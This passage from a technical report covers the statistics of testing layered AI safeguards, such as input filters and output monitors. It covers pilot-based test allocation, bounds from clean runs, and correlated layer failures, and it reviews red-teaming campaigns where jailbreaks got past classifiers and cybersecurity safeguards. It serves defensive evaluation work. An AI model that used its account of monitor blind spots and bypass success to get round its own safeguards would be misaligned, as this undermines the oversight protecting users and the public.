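Suppose the developer spends all 1,000 tests on the chat route, so the pilot is 31 attempts per layer. The output monitor lets through one attack in a hundred, so it has a $0.99^{31}$, or 73 percent, chance of stopping all 31. If it does, its estimated $a_i$ is infinite, and the allocation rule divides infinity by infinity. The input filter, which lets through one in ten, has the same problem in 4 percent of pilots. In 74 percent of pilots, at least one of the two layers records no bypasses.

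Replacing the zero with a tiny number leads to contradictory allocations. The monitor would look extremely hard to pass, so it would get nearly all the tests within the chat route, but the chat route as a whole would look almost perfectly safe and get only its minimum number of tests.

A pilot with a bypass is misleading too. One bypass in 31 attempts gives an estimated rate of 0.032, which is more than three times the true rate and the smallest estimate above zero that the pilot can give. If three attempts pass the filter and one passes the monitor, the rule gives the monitor 64 percent of the tests instead of the 77 percent it should get.

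The pilot provides even less information in the nested version. With five attempts per layer, the monitor shows no bypass in 95 percent of pilots and the filter shows none in 59 percent. Even the upload layers, with higher bypass rates of 0.3 and 0.2, show none in 17 and 33 percent. All four layers have at least one bypass in only about 1 percent of pilots.

It takes about 300 pilot attempts to reduce the chance of an empty result at the monitor to 5 percent. Under the square-root rule, a pilot of that size requires a budget of roughly 90,000 tests on the single route. In the nested version, where the first pilot is the fourth root of the budget, it requires about eight billion tests.

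### Starting from a prior

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown rate before any testing. It keeps a pilot with no bypasses from producing an infinite estimate. *Bayesian Sequential Estimation of the Reliability of a Parallel-Series System* (Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani, 2012) gives each component a beta prior, which works like a record of imaginary earlier tests. For safeguard layer $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the number of attempts stopped and $\beta_i$ the number let through, each including the imaginary ones. The estimated bypass rate is then $\beta_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$, which is never zero.

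The number of tests for each layer is proportional to $\sqrt{U_i}$, where $U_i$ is the expected value, given the pilot, of

$$p_i(1-p_i)\prod_{k\neq i} p_k^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the bypass rate, as before. Under a beta distribution, the expected value of $p_k^2$ is

$$\frac{\beta_k(\beta_k+1)}{(\alpha_k+\beta_k)(\alpha_k+\beta_k+1)}$$

The numerator in the paper is $\alpha_k(\alpha_k+1)$, both in the general formula and in the one for the pilot. That is the expected square of the probability that the layer stops an attack, which is the right numerator for a series system. A later formula for the same quantity has the correct numerator, so this is almost certainly a misprint. A program that uses the misprinted formula would reverse the allocation and send most tests to the layer that is easiest to pass.

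With the correct numerator, the factors common to all layers cancel, and the rule becomes

$$M_i \propto \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i+1}}$$

This is $\hat a_i$ with imaginary tests added and one extra bypass in the denominator. Suppose the developer uses the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and adds one imaginary stop and one imaginary bypass for each layer. If three of 31 pilot attempts pass the filter and none passes the monitor, the monitor gets 62 percent of the tests, whereas the misprinted formula would give it 32 percent. With 62 percent, the relative standard error of the chat estimate is about 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the best division and 0.46 for an equal split.

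The allocation also depends on how good the developer expects the monitor to be. The table keeps the uniform prior for the filter and changes only the prior for the monitor. The middle column assumes the pilot just described. The last column assumes a pilot with five attempts per layer and no bypasses of either layer, an outcome that occurs in 56 percent of pilots of that size.

| Imaginary tests of the monitor | Monitor's share after 31 attempts per layer | Monitor's share after 5 attempts per layer |
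|---|---|---|
| 1 stopped, 1 passed | 62% | 50% |
| 9 stopped, 1 passed | 65% | 60% |
| 99 stopped, 1 passed | 77% | 81% |

After five attempts per layer, the split still depends almost entirely on the prior. If the developer has the same prior for both layers, the split is equal. The last row comes close to the best share of 77 percent only because its prior already contains the monitor's true bypass rate.

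The Bayesian scheme has a more serious weakness in how it divides tests between routes. It gives route $j$ tests in proportion to $\sqrt{B_j w_j}$, where $w_j$ depends on how reliable the other routes look after the pilot. $B_j$ measures how hard the route itself is to estimate, but the paper defines it as an average over the prior, so the pilot cannot change it. With the same prior for all four layers of the invented stack, $B_j$ is the same for both routes. Even with perfect knowledge of the rates, the scheme would then give chat about 485 tests and upload 515, when the best split is 54 and 946. The relative standard error would be about 0.15, hardly better than with an equal split. Averaging $B_j$ over the updated distribution instead of the prior would correct this.

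### What is known about small pilots

Economists have studied the same difficulty in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Neyman allocation gives each group observations in proportion to its standard deviation, which the experimenter must estimate from a pilot. The variance of the estimated treatment effect has the same form as the leading error on a route with two layers, with standard deviations in place of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

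Most theory for this method assumes a large pilot. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, kept the pilot small while letting the main experiment grow. They found that an allocation based on the pilot can be worse than an equal split. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people in total, this happens whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, it happens between 0.81 and 1.23. Compared with an equal split, the method can at most halve the variance, but it can increase it without limit.

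The losses are larger when extreme outcomes are common. If the two groups have equal standard deviations, a pilot of 20 raises the error variance by 2.9 percent for normal outcomes, but by 17 to 26 percent for the heavy-tailed distributions that Cai and Rafi simulated. They also examined a 1,777-person savings experiment in the Philippines, where changes in bank balances varied far more in some groups than in others. Because a few balances changed enormously, the pilot would have needed about 475 to 1,015 people to beat an equal split in three of the four comparisons, and more than 2,000 in the fourth.

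When bypasses are rare, attempt outcomes behave like draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Kurtosis, the usual measure of tail weight, is 3 for a normal distribution and 98 for the outcome of an attempt that passes with probability 0.01. A pilot therefore mostly misses the rare bypasses that determine the variance.

When either estimated standard deviation is zero, Cai and Rafi use an equal split. With this rule, the relative standard error on the chat route, averaged over all possible pilots, is about 0.457, compared with 0.465 for an equal split from the start and 0.410 for the best division. The pilot achieves only about 15 percent of the possible reduction in variance because it results in an equal split three times in four. On the upload route, the pilot almost always contains bypasses, but the two layers are so similar that even the best division would improve little on an equal split,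 and noise in the pilot makes the result very slightly worse than an equal split.

Cai and Rafi tried several ways of moving the allocation partway towards an equal split. In their simulations, raising the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1 worked best, where 0 gives an equal split and 1 gives the usual allocation. This limits the damage from a misleading pilot, but it still needs a rule for when an estimated standard deviation is zero.

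Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, encountered the problem of zeros when estimating a language model's average success rate over a benchmark of 19 to 100 tasks, with a budget of 8 to 64 attempts per task. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a task in the pilot, the estimated variance for that task is zero, so the ordinary method typically gives it only one more attempt. Even with settings chosen in hindsight, that method reduced the variance of the estimated average by only 6 to 9 percent compared with an equal split, while an allocation based on the true rates would have reduced it by about 60 percent.

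Shen and colleagues did better by estimating a common distribution for all the tasks in a benchmark and using it as the prior for each one. Averaged over 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance by 13 percent with 8 attempts per task and by 34 percent with 64. Separate priors for each task reduced it by 10 and 33 percent, though the prior was again chosen with hindsight. For safeguards, a developer can mainly use this work to smooth the zeros, since four layers provide much less data to pool than dozens of tasks. The allocation also differs, because a layer that attacks almost never pass needs the most tests on its route, whereas a task that the model almost never solves adds little variance to a benchmark average and so needs few attempts.

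### When the pilot sets the sample sizes

The variance formula used here assumes that the tester chooses the number of tests in advance. In the two-stage design, that number depends on the pilot results, which also go into the final estimate. Benkamra and colleagues still use this formula in their proof. The result is only an approximation, though a good one when the pilot is a tiny part of a large budget.

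The effect on a layer's estimated rate is easy to calculate. If $k$ of $L$ pilot attempts pass and the layer gets $M$ tests in total, the pooled rate has an expected value, given the pilot, of

$$p + \frac{k - Lp}{M}$$

If $M$ were fixed, the second term would average to zero over all pilots. But in the two-stage design, a pilot with few bypasses usually leads to a larger $M$, so later tests dilute an unusually low pilot rate more than an unusually high one. This makes the pooled rate slightly too high on average. For the monitor, with the uniform prior and three pilot bypasses of the filter, the excess is about 0.4 percent of the true rate, which is negligible beside a relative standard error of about 40 percent.

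A developer who wants to eliminate the bias can discard the pilot results, as Noble's estimator does. The formula for fixed sizes holds exactly for the remaining tests, given the second-stage sample sizes. This leaves 62 of the chat route's 1,000 tests out of the estimate. Shen and colleagues keep the pilot by calculating a separate rate for each stage and combining the two with a weight chosen before testing. Each stage's rate is correct on average, so the combined rate is too. The product of several layers' combined rates is also correct on average, because the pilots are independent of one another and the second-stage results are independent given the pilots.

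Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, calculate exactly when adapting helps for another such estimator. It starts from the pilot average and corrects it with the later results, weighted by how likely each option was to be sampled. Its error combines the error from the pilot stage, the variance from the later sampling, and a term that grows when the pilot average is wrong and the option has a low chance of further sampling. Adapting helps if a better division reduces the error by more than estimating that division adds to it.

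For two options with normally distributed results and a pilot of $N_1$ tests in total, a sufficient condition for beating equal sampling is

$$\left(1+\frac{2}{N_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{N_1-2}{N_1-6}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

With $a_1$ and $a_2$ in place of the standard deviations and a pilot of 62 tests, the left side is 1.07. The right side is 1.04 for the upload route and 1.81 for the chat route. The condition fails for upload, which matches the slight loss found above, but it holds easily for chat, where the pilot achieves little. This mismatch for chat arises because the condition assumes normally distributed results, under which a pilot's estimated variance is never zero. The condition is therefore unreliable for a layer whose pilot may well contain no bypass.

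### How large the pilot should be

Theoretical papers often recommend a small pilot. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) sets the first stage at $\sqrt{T}$ tests in total when comparing two groups, and handles very small variance estimates separately. But Hardwick and Stout (2002), in *Optimal Few-Stage Designs*, used a computer to find the best design for a given budget and prior, and the best designs for a product of two rates had much larger pilots.

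Their method works backwards. For every possible first-stage result, the program finds the second-stage division with the smallest expected error. It then compares all possible first stages, weighting each result by its probability under the prior. The first stage can give the two layers different numbers of tests, and the calculation does not require a large budget.

For two rates with uniform priors and 100 tests, the best first stage has 42 tests in total. Noble's formula gives between 10 and 24 for the rates that Hardwick and Stout tried, partly because Noble's final estimate does not use the first-stage results. Across budgets from 10 to 1,000 tests, the best first-stage size grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.817, which is faster than its square root. At 1,000 tests, Hardwick and Stout's fitted line gives a first stage of about 270 tests, while the square-root rule gives 62 for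 two layers.

The figure of 270 does not apply directly to the chat route. A uniform prior treats a bypass rate of 0.5 as being as plausible as 0.01, and Hardwick and Stout minimised the absolute error, which is largest when both rates are high. The method would apply if the developer used priors concentrated on low rates. It handles two layers, and in the general case the computing time for two stages grows with the fifth power of the budget, so doubling the budget multiplies the computing time by about 32.

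Hardwick and Stout also warn against always testing every part equally in the pilot. In one example, the aim was to estimate the difference between two rates, with a penalty for each failure, and the prior strongly suggested that one rate was low and the other high. A three-stage design with an equal first stage and plausible stage lengths was only 79 percent as efficient as testing one unit at a time, while the best two-stage design was 99.7 percent as efficient. A developer with good evidence that the monitor is much harder to pass than the filter should therefore test the monitor more from the start.

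Another option is to keep updating the division of tests after the pilot. Rekab and Cheng (2013), in *An accelerated sequential sampling for estimating the reliability of N-parallel systems*, use the pilot to allocate only half of the remaining tests. They run the other half one at a time, updating the estimates after each result. In simulations with 100 tests, the variance was up to 20 percent lower than with the earlier batch scheme by Enaya and colleagues. The variance was still about 30 percent above the optimum when one pair of components was far less reliable than the other. Their printed rule, like the batch scheme's, leaves out the weight for routes.

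This approach suits a layer whose pilot let no attacks through. If the developer gives the monitor the whole first half of the remaining tests because its $\hat a_i$ is infinite, the monitor will have faced 500 attempts by the end of that half. The chance that none of them has passed is less than 1 percent, and the developer can use the second half to correct the division. Testing one at a time is practical with automated attacks but slow with human red-teamers.

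Waiting for pilot results takes time even when the tests are automatic. Shen and colleagues found that when they waited for the whole pilot, their evaluations took 34 percent longer than with equal sampling at 8 attempts per task, and 11 percent longer at 64. Starting some likely second-stage attempts before the pilot had finished reduced these delays to 11 and 7 percent, but meant discarding a few results.

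### Finding the leaky route

A small pilot is much more useful for dividing tests between routes than within them. Suppose the developer of the invented stack uses 124 tests to give each of the four layers 31 attempts, instead of the 5 in the nested version. In about 999 of 1,000 pilots, at least one attempt passes each upload layer. Typically, nine attempts pass one upload layer and six pass the other. The chat route's estimated bypass probability is usually zero, and otherwise far below the upload route's.

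The developer can then ignore the exact allocation rule and split all 876 remaining tests equally between the upload route's layers. The relative standard error of the estimate for both routes is about 0.12, practically the same as with the best division. It is 0.16 if every layer gets 250 tests.

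## What can a limited number of trials show when bypasses are rare?

When a layer stops every attempt, as the output monitor usually does in a pilot of 31 attempts, its estimated bypass rate and the estimated variance are both zero. These estimates are the same after 10 blocked attempts as after 10,000, although 10,000 are much stronger evidence that bypasses are rare. A developer therefore needs an upper bound, which is the highest bypass rate that could plausibly have produced no bypasses in that many attempts.

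### The rule of three

If attempts are independent draws from the same set of attacks, a layer with bypass rate $p$ stops $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a layer's true bypass rate were above the bound, the tests would produce no bypasses less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on how good the layer seemed before the tests, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

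After 31 attempts with no bypass, the upper bound on the output monitor's bypass rate is 0.092, about nine times its true rate. After 1,000 end-to-end tests with no bypass, the upper bound for the chat route is 0.003, three times its true rate. One bypass in $n$ attempts raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

Even with a bound of 0.003, up to about 3,000 attacks could succeed if attackers made a million attempts of the same kind on a widely used product. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that outputs too rare to appear in testing can become noticeable once a model is in wide use. To estimate how often a small story-writing model writes text that is very hard to read, they sample from a distorted distribution in which such text is common, then weight the samples to undo the distortion. This method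 requires knowing the original distribution, which is known for a language model's outputs but not for the attacks that people will invent.

### Two layers with 500 clean tests each

Suppose a developer sends 500 attempts at each of two layers and none passes. If the layers are independent, the stack bypass probability is $p_1p_2$, and its 95% bound is the largest value of $p_1p_2$ for which

$$(1-p_1)^{500}(1-p_2)^{500} \ge 0.05$$

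The product of the two rates is largest when they are equal. The condition then becomes $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$, so each rate is about 0.003 and their product is about 0.000009.

(Multiplying the layers' separate bounds of 0.006 would give 0.000036. That is too cautious, because two layers with those rates would both produce clean runs only one time in 400.)

If the layers are not assumed to be independent, the stack bypass probability can be as high as the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. This minimum is again largest when the two rates are equal, at 0.003. A thousand end-to-end tests with no bypasses give the same equation and the same bound.

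| Clean tests | Assumption about the layers | 95% bound on stack bypass probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 on each layer | Independent | 0.000009 |
| 500 on each layer | None | 0.003 |
| 1,000 end to end | None | 0.003 |

The first two rows use the same test results, so the more than 300-fold difference between them comes entirely from the assumption. Without that assumption, supporting a bound of 0.000009 would take about 335,000 end-to-end tests with no bypasses. If both layers have the same blind spot, perhaps because they learned from similar data, the true bypass rate could be as high as 0.003.

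If the same 1,000 tests are split among three layers and none finds a bypass, the bound under independence falls to about 0.00000003, even though each layer gets fewer tests, while the bound without independence stays at 0.003.

The independence assumption also determines whether the division of tests matters. With $n_1$ clean tests on one layer and $n_2$ on the other, the bound under independence is about $2.25/(n_1n_2)$. An equal split makes this smallest, which agrees with Bishop and Povyakalo's result. Without the assumption, the bound depends only on $n_1+n_2$, so it is 0.003 for any division of 1,000 clean tests, even if all of them go to a single layer.

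If we don't assume that the layers fail independently, end-to-end tests give a tighter upper bound than layer tests on the chat route, reversing the earlier comparison. With the best division of 1,000 layer tests, about 8 of 768 attempts pass the output monitor. This gives an upper bound of 0.019 on the monitor's bypass rate, which is also the bound for the whole route. One success in 1,000 end-to-end tests gives a bound of 0.0047, about a quarter of that.

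### How much a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound does not tell a developer how much more confident to be that a system is safe. Kaur calculates this by comparing two possible rates, an unacceptable one, $p_u$, and an acceptable one, $p_s$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

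A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Suppose, for example, that the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A clean run on all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark, gives a ratio of 0.77, so even odds become about three to four. For the same two rates, 1,000 clean end-to-end tests of the chat route would give a ratio of 0.61.

The table gives the number of clean trials Kaur calculates for different standards of evidence. In each column, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

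| Standard of evidence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds change by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Clean run less than 5% likely at the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds change by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds change by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator might need the last row. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, releasing it makes sense only after the odds that it is safe have risen by a factor of 100.

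Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a given budget. With 100,000 trials, a clean result, meaning no bypasses, can change the odds by a factor of two only if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.000014. Comparing against a perfectly safe system, rather than one with a nonzero acceptable rate, would lower this boundary to about 0.000007, so the choice of acceptable rate matters little. The rate of 0.000009 for two independent layers is below Kaur's boundary of 0.000014, so even 100,000 clean end-to-end tests would change the odds between that rate and half of it by a factor of only about 1.6.

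Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, but the algebra is simple enough for anyone to check. Kaur concludes that with 520 prompts and an unacceptable failure rate of 1 percent, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Both results favor the safer system, because a system with the unacceptable rate would fail about five times on average. A single failure counts against the system only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27 percent.

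The same reasoning applies to skilled red-teaming. A test provides evidence only if safe and unsafe systems would tend to give different results. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign finds a hole in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign would also find holes in 85 percent of safe systems, the factor is only 1.5, and if it would find them in 90 percent of both kinds, finding nothing is no evidence.

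Developers therefore need to know how often their red team succeeds against a system known to be weak, which Kaur calls a positive control. For a safeguard stack, the control could be the same stack with one layer switched off.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ is among the best-documented campaigns. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues also report campaigns against three earlier designs. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently across attempts.

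| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

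The production system has the lowest rate, but a single event is weak evidence. If the system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and the oldest system 4 to 5 percent of the time.

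The oldest system is also a rough positive control, since red-teamers working in a similar way did find holes in it. The comparison is inexact because, before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced half of the target questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Better preparation should have made holes easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

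Anthropic calls the figure of 0.005 per thousand a "detection rate", meaning the rate at which red-teamers detected vulnerabilities. It divides the number of successful attack methods by the number of individual queries, so it is not a stack bypass probability. A method counts as successful only if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, so the one successful method must have produced at least six harmful answers. A query that extracted one harmful answer but was not part of a successful method adds only to the denominator.

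The denominator also includes queries that may not have been attacks. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, Anthropic counted only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time. Someone with 10 refusals in 100 queries would contribute all 100, even if the other 90 were not attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, and about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. This rate per attack is nearly 3,000 times the published rate of 0.005 per thousand, so a reader who took the published rate for the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds could be badly wrong. The 1.4 percent is not the production system's bypass rate either, because the probe was working alone and the exchanges were a selected set of jailbreaks.

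The published rate also applies only to attempts like those made by the people who took part. In the bounty programme against the cascade of two external classifiers, no participant found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. By the rule of three, zero successes in 569,000 attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.000005 on the success rate. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks for that system, meaning methods that work on most questions in a domain.

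### Attempts by the same person

The bounds so far treat every attempt as an independent trial. The campaign against the production system included 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. At that rate, many attempts were probably scripted or small variations on earlier ones, and a variation on a failed attack is likely to fail for the same reason.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. If each person makes $m$ attempts and the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person is $\rho$, the effective number of attempts is

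$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For rare bypasses, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that a person's second attempt passes if their first one did. This can be high, since people reuse a jailbreak that works. The effective number of attempts cannot exceed the number of people divided by $\rho$, however many attempts each person makes.

Suppose 100 people had made the 198,000 attempts, 1,980 each, and $\rho$ were 0.01. The effective number of attempts would be about 9,500. No participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, so the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0003 instead of 0.000015. Kaur cautions that using an effective number in a formula for independent trials is only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each person has a different success rate. That model gives a bound of 0.0001, or 0.0006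 if $\rho$ is 0.1. These are about 7 and 40 times the bound for independent attempts.

Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt builds on the result of the last. A second trial requires a different person, or at least a fresh start without anything learned from the first. Counted this way, if 100 people all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next such person succeeds is about 3 percent. This may be the more useful number for a developer worried about skilled attackers.

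Testing can also be measured in hours. If vulnerabilities turned up at a constant rate, finding one in 1,736 hours of work would give an upper bound of about one per 366 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 366 hours in a week.

Published reports often omit the information needed to choose between these units. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. One of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI companies and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine described how the trials depended on one another.

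### Clean results and quick breaks in 2026

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested models from four companies with the same attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team built the attacks from 67 basic techniques, such as role-play and text encodings. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

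| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Grok and Gemini act as positive controls. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable to random combinations as Gemini, the chance of finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 of them would have been about one in 80 million. The zero results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore strong evidence that both are better protected against these attacks.

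These results are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of random combinations could still work. The 67 techniques have more than 100 million valid combinations, so if the random attacks were a fair sample, some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain among these combinations alone. Timm and colleagues express their result as a lower bound on the cost of finding one by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts the bound at $14,000 for the two strongest models, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5, and warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

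Scoring errors make results of zero even weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic evaluator with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6 percent of true jailbreaks. If the evaluator missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score only about 69 percent and would not count as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to count as universal.

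Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes interim findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute warns against using these times to compare models, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

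A public bug bounty that tested similar safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5. Even if every attempt had failed, the upper bound of 0.00003 on the success rate per attempt would be weak evidence about the institute's red-teamers, who were not a random sample of bounty participants. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A test of that claim should count each expert campaign as one trial. If ten campaigns all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26 percent.

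In another test in Fable 5's system card, the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on a software exploitation benchmark, with no attempt to disguise the requests. Three misses in 410 give an upper bound of about 1.9 percent on the miss rate if the runs are independent. But the benchmark has only 41 software flaws, with ten runs on each. If runs on the same flaw had a correlation of 0.1, the 410 runs would give about as much information as 216 independent ones. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, so they did not necessarily stop flagged runs before any harm occurred.

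Other published results omit the number of trials. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older type of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Converting that computing time into an upper bound on the bypass rate requires knowing how many separate attacks OpenAI ran. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the model after Fable 5. The weight of that statement depends on how many independent campaigns looked for one and how often such campaigns succeed against weaker systems.

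Past results also affect how reassuring a campaign that finds no bypass should be. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (December 2025) described the AI Security Institute's review of its tests. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Given that record, the odds that a new system has a bypass are high before testing begins. If those odds are 19 to 1, a campaign that finds no bypass and cuts them by a factor of nine still leaves them at about 2 to 1.

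## What happens to the estimate when layers fail together?

The product estimate is correct only if the layers are independent. If attacks that pass one layer are more likely than others to pass the next, the estimate is too low. The size of the error depends on the correlation between the layers, written $\rho$. Score each attempt as 1 if it passes a layer and 0 if the layer stops it. For two layers with bypass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that an attempt passes both is exactly

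$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds regardless of why the layers fail together. The table applies it to the invented stack, where the chat layers have bypass rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and the upload layers have rates of 0.3 and 0.2.

| Correlation between the two layers | Chat route | Upload route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
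| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.078 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.115 |

On the chat route, the correlation cannot go above about 0.30, because a route never lets through more attacks than its best layer does. At that maximum, every attack that passes the output monitor also passes the input filter, so the filter adds no protection.

Dividing the formula by $p_1p_2$ shows why the chat route is so sensitive:

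$$\frac{P}{p_1p_2} = 1 + \rho\,a_1a_2$$

Here $a_i = \sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$, the same quantity that sets each layer's share of the tests. The product $a_1a_2$ is about 30 for the chat route and 3 for the upload route, so a correlation of 0.01 raises the bypass probability by about 30 percent on the chat route and 3 percent on the upload route. A small correlation distorts the estimate more when the layers are harder to pass.

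With 1,000 well-divided layer tests, the product estimate for the chat route has a standard error of about 0.0004, or 41 percent in relative terms. A correlation $\rho$ of only 0.014 between the layers' failures makes the estimate too low by the same amount. If the correlation is 0.1, the true probability is 0.004, but the estimate still centres on 0.001. Ten times as many tests would reduce the standard error to about 0.00013, and the developer would more confidently report a range of roughly 0.0007 to 0.0013. More tests on separate layers cannot correct the underestimate, because $\rho$ depends on how the same attack fares at both layers.

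The estimate for both routes is less affected. If the layers on each route have a correlation of 0.1 and the routes are independent, an attacker who tries both gets through with probability 0.082 instead of 0.061. The gap is still about three standard errors.

### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if the teams that build them never communicate. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why this happens with computer programs. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$. Later authors call $\theta$ the difficulty function.

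For safeguards, $x$ is an attack and $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a layer, drawn at random from those that developers might build, lets it through. For any one attack, two separately built layers fail independently, so the attack passes both with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over attacks gives

$$P = E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared average is the product estimate. The variance is positive unless every attack is equally hard to stop, so even if the two teams work independently, that is not enough to make their layers fail independently.

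Suppose 10 percent of attacks are hard to stop and pass each of two layers 91 percent of the time, while the rest pass each layer 1 percent of the time. Each layer's bypass rate is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.1, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 0.01. The true probability of passing both is 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 0.083. An attack that has passed one layer is very probably a hard one, so the other layer stops it only 17 percent of the time. A third layer of the same kind would lower the probability to 0.075, and ten layers in total would lower it to 0.039.

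The effect can occur even when few inputs are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives an example in which 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if their failures were independent.

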